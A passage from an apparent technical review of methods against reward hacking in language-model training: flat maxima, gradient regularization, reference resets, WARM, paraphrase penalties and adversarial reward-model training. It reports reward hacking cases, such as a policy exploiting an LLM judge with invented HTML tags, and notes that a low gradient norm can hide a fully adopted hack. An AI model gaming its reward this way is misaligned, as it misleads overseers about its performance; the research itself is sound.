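| What changes | The scores of given responses | Which responses the policy writes |
| Slope along citations in head (1, 5) | Does not affect the training loss | Affects J if the policy can vary citations |
| Head multiplied by 5 | Training loss becomes flatter | J becomes five times as steep |
| Main blind spot | Features that the training pairs never vary | Responses that no small change in φ makes likely |

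### Flat reward and robust actions

Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, connect flatness in φ to robustness in continuous actions. They define a maximum as flat with radius ρ if no change in φ of length up to ρ alters the expected total reward. Their policy draws each action from a Gaussian distribution with a learned mean and a fixed covariance.

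1. A small change ε in φ moves the mean action by about Mε, where M is the policy's Jacobian.
2. The noise around the mean stays the same, so moving the mean by Mε is equivalent to adding Mε to every action.
3. At a flat maximum, the expected reward does not change for any ε up to length ρ, so it does not change for these shifts in the actions either.

Lee and Yoon tested the idea on simulated robots by adding SAM to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. After training, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the actions.

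| Average reward | PPO, no noise | PPO, noise | SAM+PPO, no noise | SAM+PPO, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,758 | 1,469 | 6,523 | 4,949 |
| Hopper | 3,217 | 1,467 | 3,766 | 2,312 |
| Walker2d | 4,883 | 607 | 5,129 | 2,033 |

With SAM, the HalfCheetah policy kept 76% of its reward under noise, compared with 31% without it. SAM also reduced the largest Hessian eigenvalue in all three tasks, for example from 15,193 to 276 on HalfCheetah. But eigenvalues are hard to compare across tasks. The Hopper policy trained without SAM had an eigenvalue of 131 but kept 46% of its reward.

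The policies in this test received the simulation's true reward, and the noise disturbed their actions. In reward hacking, the policy responds as it was trained to, but the score is wrong. Lee and Yoon also added random noise to the reward during training, which lowered PPO's score on HalfCheetah by 1,132 points and SAM+PPO's by 540. Such noise averages out over many samples, but a bias toward citations does not.

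### Which shifts the flat region covers

Lee and Yoon prove that a change of length ρ in φ can move the action by at most ‖M‖ρ, where ‖M‖ is the largest singular value of the Jacobian M, the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. This limits how far the tested shifts reach, but it does not establish their conclusion that the policy tolerates every action shift up to a length of about ‖M‖ρ. To cover every direction, the radius has to use the smallest singular value.

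Suppose one parameter moves the first component of the action by 10 per unit and another moves the second component by 0.1 per unit. With ρ = 0.1, the tested shifts reach a distance of 1 along the first component but only 0.01 along the second. The guarantee therefore covers shifts in every direction only up to length 0.01.

Ackermann and colleagues take the same step in Appendix B. They assume that the Jacobian has full row rank, which makes the smallest singular value positive but doesn't determine its size. Their formula still uses the largest singular value.

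A second difficulty is that a single change in φ shifts the actions in all situations at once. Lee and Yoon's definition of robustness allows the action to shift differently at every time step, and one change in φ may not be able to produce all of those shifts together.

### From a flat maximum to an accurate reward

Ackermann and colleagues use the link between parameters and actions to argue that flatness in φ keeps a learned reward accurate. They treat a response as a continuous action from a Gaussian policy.

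**Gradient regularization favours flat maxima.** It subtracts a multiple of ‖∇J‖² from the reward. If the gradient is small throughout a neighbourhood of φ, J cannot change much there. The gradient is zero at the top of every peak, sharp or flat, so the penalty is larger on sharp peaks only because training usually keeps φ slightly away from the top. For J = −½hφ², the squared gradient at a distance of 0.1 from the maximum is 0.01 if h = 1 and 1 if h = 10.

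**A flat maximum limits the reward's slope.** Proposition 3.3 assumes that the reward's gradient with respect to the action changes by at most C per unit of distance. Suppose the average reward falls by at most q when the mean action moves by up to D in any direction, and let n be the average length of the policy's noise. The slope of the reward at the mean action is then at most

G = q/D + CD/2 + Cn

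The first two terms limit the slope of the average reward. If that slope were larger, moving a distance D downhill would lower the average by more than q. The third term covers the difference between the slope of the average and the slope at the mean action.

Call a pair of responses steep if they are within distance δ of each other but their scores differ by more than K. If K/δ exceeds G, a pair can be steep only when at least one response is more than (K/δ − G)/C from the mean. The probability of a steep pair is therefore at most twice the probability that the noise exceeds that length.

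**Steep pairs imply reward-model error.** Proposition 3.4 assumes that the true reward has Lipschitz constant L*, so the true scores of two responses within distance δ differ by at most L*δ. If K is larger than this, the reward model is overconfident on every steep pair. Its average Bradley-Terry loss then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2(σ(K) − σ(L*δ))² · P(steep pair)

With K = 3 and L*δ = 0.5, people prefer either response in a steep pair at most 62% of the time, but the model predicts that they prefer one of them more than 95% of the time. If 5% of pairs are steep, the excess loss is at least 0.011.

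### How much the propositions guarantee

A flat maximum limits the number of steep pairs, and steep pairs set a minimum for the excess loss, so the two propositions together do not give an upper bound on the reward model's loss. Removing steep pairs lowers the minimum but leaves other errors in place. For example, a reward model that returned −r* would reverse every preference, but it would have no steep pairs because its scores would vary exactly as fast as the true ones.

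The bound on the slope also stays above zero when J is perfectly flat. In that case q is zero and D can be as small as we like, because a flat region contains smaller flat regions, but the term Cn remains. For a Gaussian policy with 100 action dimensions and a standard deviation of 0.1 in each, n is about 1. With C = 2, G cannot fall below 2. The proposition then gives no useful limit on pairs with a slope K/δ of 4, because about half of all actions lie outside the protected radius of 1. At a slope of 5, the radius is 1.5 and almost no actions lie outside it.

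Using the correct singular value can make the bound much looser. The two distances in the Jacobian example are D = 1 and D = 0.01. With q = 0.5 and the same C and n, G is 3.5 for the first and 52 for the second.

With a single prompt, flatness is unnecessary for the first part of the argument. The gradient of J is zero at any exact maximum. If the Jacobian has full row rank, the chain rule then makes the slope of the average reward zero as well, however sharp the maximum is. This follows from the paper's assumptions but is not in the paper. Flatness can still matter when training stops short of a maximum, or when several prompts share parameters and their slopes cancel. Otherwise the conclusion depends on the assumed limit C, and a small C already means that the reward has no abrupt peaks.

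Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes a Gaussian policy, which a language model is not. To define a distance between texts, they suggest using a representation that captures meaning, such as the model's hidden states. They also note that the true reward in a reasoning task may not be Lipschitz, because only one answer may be correct.

### Gradient regularization in practice

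Computing the gradient of ‖∇J‖² exactly would require second derivatives. Ackermann and colleagues instead compute the policy gradient, move φ a small step in the direction that lowers the reward, and compute the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients, divided by the step's scale, estimates the penalty's gradient. In their mathematics experiments, the penalty strength and the step scale are both 0.001, so according to their pseudocode the update reduces to the gradient at the shifted weights, as in SAM, except that the step's length depends on the gradient.

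Regularization adds little to the total training time because generating responses takes most of it. On eight GPUs, generation took 7.4 seconds per update, and regularization raised the time for the update itself from 60 to 150 milliseconds.

To save time, the method reuses the same responses for both gradients, although the shifted policy would generate slightly different ones. It also leaves the embedding and output layers unperturbed. In single runs with Pythia 1B on TL;DR, the best win rate was 58.4% with reused responses and 53.0% with new ones. Perturbing every layer gave at most 53.6%.

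#### Reference resets

Ackermann and colleagues also study a less direct method, reference resets, which replace the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy, usually every 200 steps. They argue that stochastic gradient descent drifts toward flatter regions once the reward stops rising, so training long enough between resets should have a similar effect to an explicit penalty.

On TL;DR, resets raised the win rate, as judged by a gold reward model, from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen2.5 0.5B. The win rate for Qwen2.5 1.5B changed little, from 82.5% to 82.0%.

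Resets also weaken the KL penalty, which could explain the gains even if flatness plays no role. With a fixed reference, the best policy is proportional to the reference times exp(r/β). Using that policy as the next reference multiplies by exp(r/β) again, so after k rounds the best policy is the same as with a penalty of β/k and no resets. Ackermann and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing resets with either a lower constant β or a β that decreased during training. The decreasing β helped, but neither matched resets. In one comparison, resets with β = 0.3 and a constant β of 0.06 reached similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets.

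These controls rule out a weaker penalty as the full explanation, but they do not establish that flatness is the cause. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the advantage over a falling β to the new reference, which keeps the policy close to the good region it has just found. That effect does not require the region to be flat.

#### Gradient norm, sharpness and reward-model loss

The most direct evidence for the theory comes from a Pythia 1B run with resets. Ackermann and colleagues tracked the gradient norm, the sharpness of J and the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses. They measured sharpness as the largest fall in J among 32 random perturbations of φ, and computed the loss from the gold model's preferences. After each reset, the gradient norm rose sharply while the reward increased. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, sharpness and loss fell together.

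The repeated pattern is more informative than a single trend over a whole run, but a change in the diversity of responses could also produce it. If the policy's responses to a prompt become more alike, their margins shrink, and so do their advantages, which reduces the policy gradient. A pair that the reward model ranks wrongly by 6 points has a loss of 6.0, but if the two responses become nearly identical, the loss falls to about 0.69. The average loss can therefore fall even if the reward model judges responses no better than before. Comparing the loss at equal margins, or at equal distances between responses, would help separate the two explanations.

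In another experiment, strong gradient regularization reduced the reward model's loss below its value at the start of training. Ackermann and colleagues did not see this with a KL penalty or resets. The same question about diversity applies to this result.

### Results with explicit regularization

The next table gives win rates against reference responses on AlpacaFarm and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The policies are Qwen2.5 models. In the judge columns, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, given the correct answer, scored each solution for correctness. In the rule columns, a program checked the answer. Both settings also rewarded correct formatting.

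| | AlpacaFarm 0.5B | AlpacaFarm 1.5B | AlpacaFarm 3B | GSM8K judge 0.5B | GSM8K judge 1.5B | GSM8K rule 0.5B | GSM8K rule 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% | – | – | – | – |
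| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

The clearest case of reward hacking is the 1.5B policy trained with a judge. Without regularization, its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. In the corresponding 0.5B run, the policy learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the gradient norm rose as this began. With gradient regularization, the 1.5B policy reached 67.8% accuracy and the 0.5B policy reached 41.0%.

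On AlpacaFarm, the 3B policy gained 6.4 points over the KL penalty, while the smaller policies gained less than 2. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole 1.5B experiment, including reward training, three times. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points, but resets did best with the most accurate reward model. GPT-4.1-Nano both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so these win rates would not reveal a policy that exploits GPT-4.1-Nano's biases.

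Some comparisons may understate how well the alternatives to gradient regularization perform. For GSM8K, Ackermann and colleagues used a conservative KL penalty strength from their other experiments instead of tuning it. On TL;DR with Pythia 1B, the best gradient-regularized run in their ablations reached 58.4%, below the 62.2% they report elsewhere for a tuned KL penalty and the 78.1% for resets. These runs may differ in length and other settings, but the results make it harder to conclude that explicit regularization is generally better.

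The rule-based results also suggest that reward accuracy is only part of the explanation, and that gradient regularization helps optimization even without a flawed learned reward. A program that checks answers makes few errors for a policy to exploit, yet gradient regularization still improved accuracy by 3 to 4 points over no regularization. Ackermann and colleagues attribute part of this to the policy optimizing less for the easy formatting reward. On the hardest questions in MATH, a harder problem set, the regularized policy kept improving, from 11.7% to 16.2%, while the unregularized policy peaked at 15.2% and ended at 14.3%.

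### Flat but wrong maxima

Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favour flat maxima where the reward is wrong, which could cause reward hacking. A low gradient norm would then be falsely reassuring. They did not observe this and know of no proxy reward with such maxima. However, the inflated scores that Tiwari and colleagues found on wide peaks of process reward models may be an example, at least in the space of token sequences.

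Evolution strategies raise the same issue in a simpler form. These algorithms add Gaussian noise to the policy's weights, score each perturbed policy and update φ toward the perturbations that scored well. In the notation of this section, the update that *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) sets out is

φ ← φ + α · average of Zᵢεᵢ

where εᵢ is a perturbation, Zᵢ is its reward after standardization and α is the learning rate. This approximately maximizes the average reward in a neighbourhood of φ, so it favours wide peaks. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the approach to language models with billions of parameters and report less reward hacking than with reinforcement learning.

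Suppose the reward has two bell-shaped peaks along one parameter, one with height 10 and width 0.1 and the other with height 5 and width 3. If noise with standard deviation 1 is added to the parameter, the average reward at the top is about 1.0 for the narrow peak and 4.7 for the wide one. The algorithm therefore favors the wide peak, and whether this helps or hurts depends on which peak is a hack.

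A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Replacing RL w Parameter Based Evolutionary Strategies* doubts that hacks are more brittle in general. Whether a strategy counts as a hack depends on what people wanted, and the commenter sees no reason for that to correlate with how sensitive the strategy is to changes in the weights. The commenter proposes measuring the reward around hacked solutions and comparing it with the reward in other regions. Ackermann and colleagues' run with a judge is some evidence of brittleness, but only for one kind of hack.

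Language models can also reach flatness by putting nearly all their probability on one response, which a Gaussian policy with fixed covariance cannot do. Suppose a policy chooses between an honest response and a hacked one that scores 5 points higher, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the hack. If the hack has probability p, the gradient of J is 5p(1 − p), which is 1.25 at p = 50%, 0.05 at 99% and 0.0005 at 99.99%. The gradient norm therefore rises as a rare hack becomes common and nearly vanishes once the policy always hacks, much as sharpness did in the attacks on classifiers. A developer monitoring the gradient norm would need to watch for the rise, because the later low value looks the same as successful training.

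Randomness in the policy can also affect flatness. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier work that associates flat minima with policies trained to keep their choices random, and finds that this training smooths the objective. Comparing the flatness of two policies without also comparing their randomness can therefore be misleading.

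### Flat-RLVR

*Flat-RLVR* applies SAM to the policy's weights to keep its solutions varied. Training on verifiable rewards tends to concentrate a language model on a few ways of solving each problem. The model becomes more likely to succeed on its first attempt, but with 256 attempts it may solve fewer problems than before training.

The paper's theory concerns the gap in log-probability between two correct responses, one more likely than the other. SAM adds a correction to each update. Under Proposition 4.5, the gap grows no faster with SAM than without it if the correction's total effect on the gap is at least as large as that of the remaining error terms. This condition is the conclusion rearranged, so the proposition doesn't show when SAM will help.

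Applying the paper's formulas to a small example that is not in the paper shows that the correction can either slow or speed up the growth of the gap. Suppose a policy chooses among two correct responses and one wrong one, with a separate parameter for each. The correction slows the growth when the correct responses have probabilities of 25% and 5% and the wrong one 70%, but speeds it up when the probabilities are 60%, 10% and 30%. SAM computes its gradient at weights where correct answers are less likely, and for a policy that is usually right, this can strengthen the push toward the more common correct response.

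The effect was favourable on average in the experiments. The measured gap grew less with SAM, and the average rise in loss under small random perturbations of φ fell from 0.443 to 0.060. The table shows accuracy averaged over five mathematics benchmarks for GRPO, a standard algorithm that compares responses to the same prompt, and for two of its variants.

| | First attempt, ordinary | First attempt, with SAM | 256 attempts, ordinary | 256 attempts, with SAM |
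|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO | 15.6% | 15.2% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO | 16.3% | 16.3% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, CISPO | 15.7% | 15.6% | 65.5% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 6.5% | 6.5% | 48.4% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, DAPO | 6.7% | 6.4% | 47.9% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CISPO | 6.7% | 6.6% | 47.4% | 48.7% |

The 256-attempt accuracy rose in all six comparisons, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped in each one. The original Qwen model could solve 64.0% of the problems. After ordinary GRPO training, it could no longer solve about 9.8% of these, compared with about 4.4% with SAM. On a programming benchmark, SAM raised the 256-attempt accuracy from 85.6% to 89.6%, still below the original model's 91.5%. It also lowered first-attempt accuracy from 56.7% to 54.5%.

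The method also centres the gradients and adjusts the size of the perturbation to each problem's difficulty, so these results do not isolate the effect of SAM. A program checks the answers, so the results concern variety among correct solutions, not errors in a learned reward.

*Flat-RLVR* and gradient regularization also depend on different parts of the curvature of J. Moving φ changes both each response's probability and the gradient of its log-probability. *Flat-RLVR* accounts for both effects in its loss, though its theory treats the second as negligible. For gradient regularization, Ackermann and colleagues reuse responses without reweighting them, so their method captures only the second effect. Reweighting would restore the first, but in their ablation the best reweighted run reached 54.6%, compared with 58.4% without reweighting. Their method's success is therefore weaker evidence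 for the flatness of J than its derivation suggests.

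## Training a reward model for flatness or for smoothness

Gradient regularization changes how the policy learns from the reward model without changing the reward model itself. A developer can also change how the reward model is trained, either to make its loss flatter with respect to its weights or to make its scores vary more smoothly across responses.

| Method | What varies during training | What it controls | Extra cost |
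|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | Weights, within a small ball | Loss on the preference pairs | A second backward pass per update |
| Weight averaging | Whole training runs | Nothing directly | Several runs, but one model in use |
| Gradient penalty | Input, by a tiny amount | Slope of the score at chosen points | Differentiating through the input gradient |
| Paraphrase training | Wording of the response | Difference in score between paraphrases | One generated paraphrase per response |
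| Adversarial training | Response, chosen by a search | Ranking of the responses found | The search, and retraining |

SAM is the most direct way to flatten a reward model's loss, but it has the least evidence behind it.

### SAM

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a reward model with SAM and then measures whether it is smoother or harder to hack. The closest use of SAM is in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which applies it in a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Kim and Sim smooth the reward while tuning an image generator, without changing the reward model's weights.

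A calculation with the two-feature reward model, not taken from a published source, gives some idea of what to expect. The head is (1, 5), its training pairs differ by 2 in accuracy and never in citations, and the SAM radius is 0.5. The worst perturbation lowers w₁ by 0.5, which cuts the margin from 2 to 1. SAM computes the gradient at this shifted head, where the prediction error is 0.27 instead of 0.12, so it raises w₁ more than twice as fast as ordinary training would. This makes the reward steeper along accuracy, while w₂ stays at 5.

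This calculation holds the features fixed. Training the whole network with SAM might also make the features less sensitive to the embeddings, because the first-layer inequality links weight gradients to input gradients. That inequality is loose for preference pairs, so the size of the effect has to be measured. A fair test would be to train two reward models on the same data, one with SAM and one without, and compare their slopes at equal margins on responses from a trained policy.

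### Weight averaging

*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) lists weight averaging among the methods known to flatten a classifier's ordinary loss. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) introduced it for reward models in *WARM*. They fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained language model, varying the data order, learning rate and dropout, and averaged the weights into a single model. Shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned models close enough together that the models on a straight line between them in weight space remain accurate, so the method doesn't work for networks trained from scratch. Training compute grows with the number of runs, but policy optimization then needs to run only one reward model, rather than every member of an ensemble.

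The experiments used the TL;DR summaries, with preference labels from the large language model PaLM-L. A policy trained against the weight average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against the best single one. Averaging the weights of two reward models also worked better than averaging their scores. PaLM-L also judged the comparisons, so we cannot tell from the results whether a policy exploits PaLM-L's biases.

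Averaging delayed reward hacking but did not eliminate it. The score from a larger control reward model rose and then fell, but the decline started later when the average included more models. Averaging ten models delayed the decline further but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the lower accuracy of the last four models kept the peak from rising.

Ramé and colleagues use a simplified two-layer model to explain the advantage of weight averaging over an ensemble. If a fraction p of the runs learns to use a certain feature, the feature's average contribution to an ensemble's score is proportional to p. In the weight-averaged model, the feature extractor passes on a fraction p of the feature and the head gives it a fraction p of its usual weight, so the contribution is proportional to p². A quirk that 20% of runs learn therefore keeps 20% of its influence in an ensemble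 but 4% after weight averaging. Consistent with this, when they swapped a quarter of the training labels, the averaged model memorized fewer of the swapped labels than the ensemble and ranked new pairs more accurately.

A bias that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full influence. Ramé and colleagues give length as an example.

Ramé and colleagues also argue that averaging makes the reward smoother in its inputs, because it reduces reliance on fragile features. This is plausible for features that only some runs learn. The argument fails for the untested slope in head (1, 5) if all runs start from the same head, because w₂ stays at 5 in every run and therefore in the average. Independent random starting heads would help more, since averaging M of them shrinks the untested part by a factor of about √M. WARM instead starts from a head already trained on fixed features, partly to keep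 the runs close enough to average.

Later results are mixed. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) averaged pairs of reward models trained with different random seeds. Averaging improved ordinary reward models only marginally. For models that output a distribution of scores, it helped more when they were trained with a regression loss, but made them worse when they were trained with maximum likelihood. *UMM-RM* (2025) averages parts of a network instead of whole runs. It expands the feed-forward layers of a reward model into several parallel "experts", trains them, and merges them back into ordinary layers with learned averaging weights. In its experiments, the merged model reduced reward hacking compared with an ordinary one, as measured by a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model. The paper lists reward smoothness as one aim of the merge, but less hacking doesn't establish that smoothness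 was the cause.

### Gradient penalties

A gradient penalty acts on smoothness directly. The usual form adds a term such as

λ·(‖∇r(z)‖ − k)²

to the training loss, which pushes the slope of the reward toward a target k at a chosen set of inputs z.

For learned rewards, this method has been used mostly in imitation learning. In generative adversarial imitation learning, one network learns to tell an expert's behaviour from an agent's, and the agent earns more reward the more its behaviour resembles the expert's. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found that, on difficult continuous control tasks, agents reached expert performance within a reasonable number of steps only if the reward network satisfied a local Lipschitz constraint. How consistently the network satisfied the constraint also strongly predicted the agent's performance.

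The paper's theory applies to any Lipschitz reward, including one learned from preferences. It bounds how steeply the agent's estimate of long-run reward can vary, which helps keep training stable. But training can be stable even when the reward is wrong, and the experiments tested whether agents could learn to imitate, not whether they exploited errors in a fixed reward.

Performance also depends on where the penalty applies, which is how the paper explains why some versions work better than others. In imitation learning, the reward network trains alongside the agent, so the penalty can apply to new behaviour as the agent produces it. A text reward model usually stays fixed during policy training, and a penalty on its slope at the preference pairs does not constrain its slope elsewhere unless the slope is the same everywhere.

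With a linear head, the reward has the same slope everywhere in feature space. If the target k is zero, the penalty on that slope is λ‖w‖², which is weight decay on the head. This penalty reduces w₂ in the head (1, 5), whereas SAM does not change it. Controlling how steeply the features change with the text would require penalizing the gradient with respect to the embeddings.

### Equal scores for paraphrases

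*reWordBench* avoids gradients and penalizes differences in score between a response and its paraphrase. For a response y with a human score s and a paraphrase y′, the training loss is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α·(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

with α = 10 in most experiments. The first term keeps the model from satisfying the second by giving every response the same score. Llama-3-70B wrote the paraphrases.

The paper then compared accuracy on the original RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, with accuracy after 28 kinds of alteration that should not affect the ranking. The alterations include typos, added punctuation and changes in answer format.

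| | Original, ordinary | Original, regularized | Altered, ordinary | Altered, regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, the alterations lowered accuracy by 16.6 points without regularization and by 8.7 points with it. The paper highlights that this roughly halves the drop, but more than half of the reduction comes from the regularized model's lower accuracy on the original questions. On Safety, the drop shrank only because the regularized model was less accurate on the original questions, and it was also less accurate on the altered ones. The paper argues that accuracy on the altered questions better indicates quality, because models may have overfitted to the original benchmark. By that measure, regularization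 helped in three of the four categories, by 3 to 4 points.

Training on the paraphrases as additional examples, without the penalty, produced a smaller gain in those three categories, so extra data alone does not explain the penalty's benefit. How the penalty helps is less clear, because it did not consistently reduce the drop from paraphrasing itself. That drop fell from 5.0 to 1.4 points on Chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 on Safety, but it barely changed on Chat Hard and rose from 4.9 to 5.5 on Reasoning. The gains on the other alterations may come partly from general regularization.

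The paper also used the reward model to choose the best of 64 responses, and to select responses for fine-tuning a policy. The results beat those from an ordinary reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. Both uses optimize against the reward model less strongly than a long reinforcement learning run would. The judge was Llama-3-70B, which also wrote the paraphrases. Later papers, such as *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), have used the benchmark to compare other training methods.

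The penalty in paraphrase training makes the reward smooth only along the changes that the paraphrasing model makes, so it would not repair head (1, 5) if the paraphrases kept the same number of citations.

### SAM against adversarial training in classifiers

Researchers have directly compared weight-side and input-side training for classifiers, but not for reward models. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) examines whether SAM alone makes a network harder to fool with adversarial inputs.

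The analysis starts from the identity between input changes and weight changes in a linear layer, then considers a simple classifier with one robust feature and many fragile ones. The fragile features have an average size of η, and an attacker can shift each feature by up to ε. Adversarial training multiplies the relative weight of the robust feature by η/(η − ε), while SAM with a weight perturbation of size ε multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ε². With η = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, adversarial training doubles the relative weight and SAM raises it by 0.7%. Sizes in weight space and input space are not directly comparable, but under the SAM formula, doubling the relative weight would take a perturbation of about 1.2, which is too large for the approximation to hold.

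Their experiments show a larger effect than this. The table gives accuracy for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The small worst-case attack can move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.125, which averages less than one brightness level per pixel value. The Pixle attack rearranges pixels without using gradients. The distortions are ordinary ones such as fog and snow.

| | Unaltered images | Small worst-case attack | Pixle | Distortions |
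|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (SGD) | 94.5% | 31.7% | 10.0% | 34.9% |
| SAM, radius 0.3 | 95.4% | 47.8% | 13.7% | 32.6% |
| Adversarial training, per-pixel limit | 84.5% | 79.5% | 26.9% | 15.7% |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean limit | 89.2% | 84.8% | 32.0% | 23.1% |

SAM made the network more robust to the small attack and slightly more accurate on unaltered images. Another table in the paper gives 57.8% instead of 47.8% for the same setting. Adversarial training increased robustness much more, but it reduced accuracy on unaltered images and took about ten times the computation of standard training.

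Zhang and colleagues recommend SAM when accuracy matters more than robustness, but their results on CIFAR-100 make the choice less clear. Adversarial training with a very small perturbation was more than twice as accurate under attack as SAM with a radius of 0.4 (57.9% compared with 25.4%), and only 4.4 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images (74.3% compared with 78.7%).

SAM's benefit also depended on the network. On CIFAR-10, it raised robustness by only 2.4 points for a wider residual network and 2.9 points for a vision transformer.

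The test closest to a reward model used DistilBERT, a small text transformer, to classify film reviews. Two attacks replaced words to change the predicted label. SAM reduced one attack's success rate from 22.7% to 17.1% and the other's from 84.1% to 74.5%, with no loss of accuracy. Adding adversarial examples from one attack to the training data worked about as well as SAM against that attack, but in one case raised the other attack's success rate to 86.8%.

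These results suggest that SAM could plausibly make a text reward model somewhat less sensitive to small edits. They don't show how much an edit could still raise the score, because a confident classifier can change its score a lot and still count as robust if it keeps the same label.

Adversarially trained networks handled the small attack well but got only 27% to 32% of images right under Pixle, and they did worse than ordinary networks on fog and snow. Their robustness to small changes did not extend to larger changes of a different kind, which matters for a reward model because a policy can rewrite its whole response.

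### Flatness of the adversarial loss

SAM flattens the ordinary loss. Stutz and colleagues measured how flat the loss on attacked inputs is in the weights of adversarially trained image classifiers. Their robust loss is the highest loss on each image when every pixel may change by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. They perturbed the weights at random, by up to half of each layer's norm, recomputed the attack for the perturbed network and recorded the rise in robust loss.

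Across many variants of adversarial training, the correlation between this rise and the robust loss on test images was 0.85, compared with 0.54 for worst-case weight perturbations. The largest Hessian eigenvalue did not correlate with robustness, and rescaling the network could change it from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 without affecting robustness. Stutz and colleagues also say that one cannot expect flatness of the ordinary loss to correlate with robustness.

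| | Errors under attack | Rise in robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62.8% | 1.21 |
| With weight averaging | 60.0% | 1.28 |
| With label smoothing | 61.2% | 0.65 |
| With Entropy-SGD | 58.6% | 0.28 |
| With adversarial weight perturbation | 54.3% | 0.35 |
| With additional unlabelled images | 48.9% | 0.32 |

Confidence probably explains part of the correlation. A network that is less confident in its wrong answers has a lower robust loss, which also has less room to rise. Label smoothing nearly halved the rise but reduced errors by only 1.6 points. Entropy-SGD, which favours wide minima, produced the flattest network in the table but not the most robust one.

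The weight-averaging result is relevant to WARM, although Stutz and colleagues averaged the weights along a single training run. Averaging is known to flatten the ordinary loss, but here the robust loss was slightly sharper with averaging. The error rate still fell by almost 3 points, so averaging can help without making the robust loss flatter.

For a reward model, this means a developer would first have to find adversarial responses and then measure flatness on them, so training for flatness would supplement adversarial training rather than replace it.

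Adversarial training can also make the loss less regular in the weights. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights can fail to be Lipschitz at some points, depending on how one limits the attack. ("Smoothness" in its title refers to the weights.) A linear classifier with score w·x illustrates this. If an attacker can change each input value by up to ε, the worst score for a positive example is

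w·x − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

As w₁ crosses zero, the derivative of this score with respect to w₁ jumps by 2ε. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change instead, the penalty is ε‖w‖ and the jump occurs only where all the weights are zero. In both cases, the penalty that causes the jump also discourages large weights, which makes the classifier smoother in its inputs. The paper found that Entropy-SGD makes the adversarial loss more regular. Walter and colleagues' adversarially trained network also ended up slightly sharper than the ordinary one, although high curvature at the final minimum is not the same as a jump in the gradient.

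### Adversarial training of reward models

For reward models, adversarial examples don't have to be close to an existing response. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate policy to search for bad responses that a target reward model scores highly. The method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to identify bad responses. It rewards the policy for finding responses that the target scores above average and the second model scores very low, and keeps only those on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.

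Bukharin and colleagues paired each response the search found with an ordinary response and marked the ordinary one as preferred, which required no human labels. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and repeated the search. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

They compared the search with attacks that make small edits. In a setting with a gold reward model, replacing words with synonyms produced a ranking error on 19% of test prompts, and on none when the altered response also had to be among the worst 5% by gold score. The trained search succeeded on every prompt under both criteria. It also worked on three leading reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters, where human judges confirmed 79% to 100% of the errors. Small edits, the main test of robustness for text classifiers, missed most of the reward models'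 weaknesses here.

Adv-RM had little effect on standard accuracy, which rose from 83.3% to 84.0% on RewardBench. It had a much larger effect on policy training. Policies trained on real preference data kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the gold-model setting, the best reward rose only slightly, and most of the benefit came from avoiding the later decline. The whole process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

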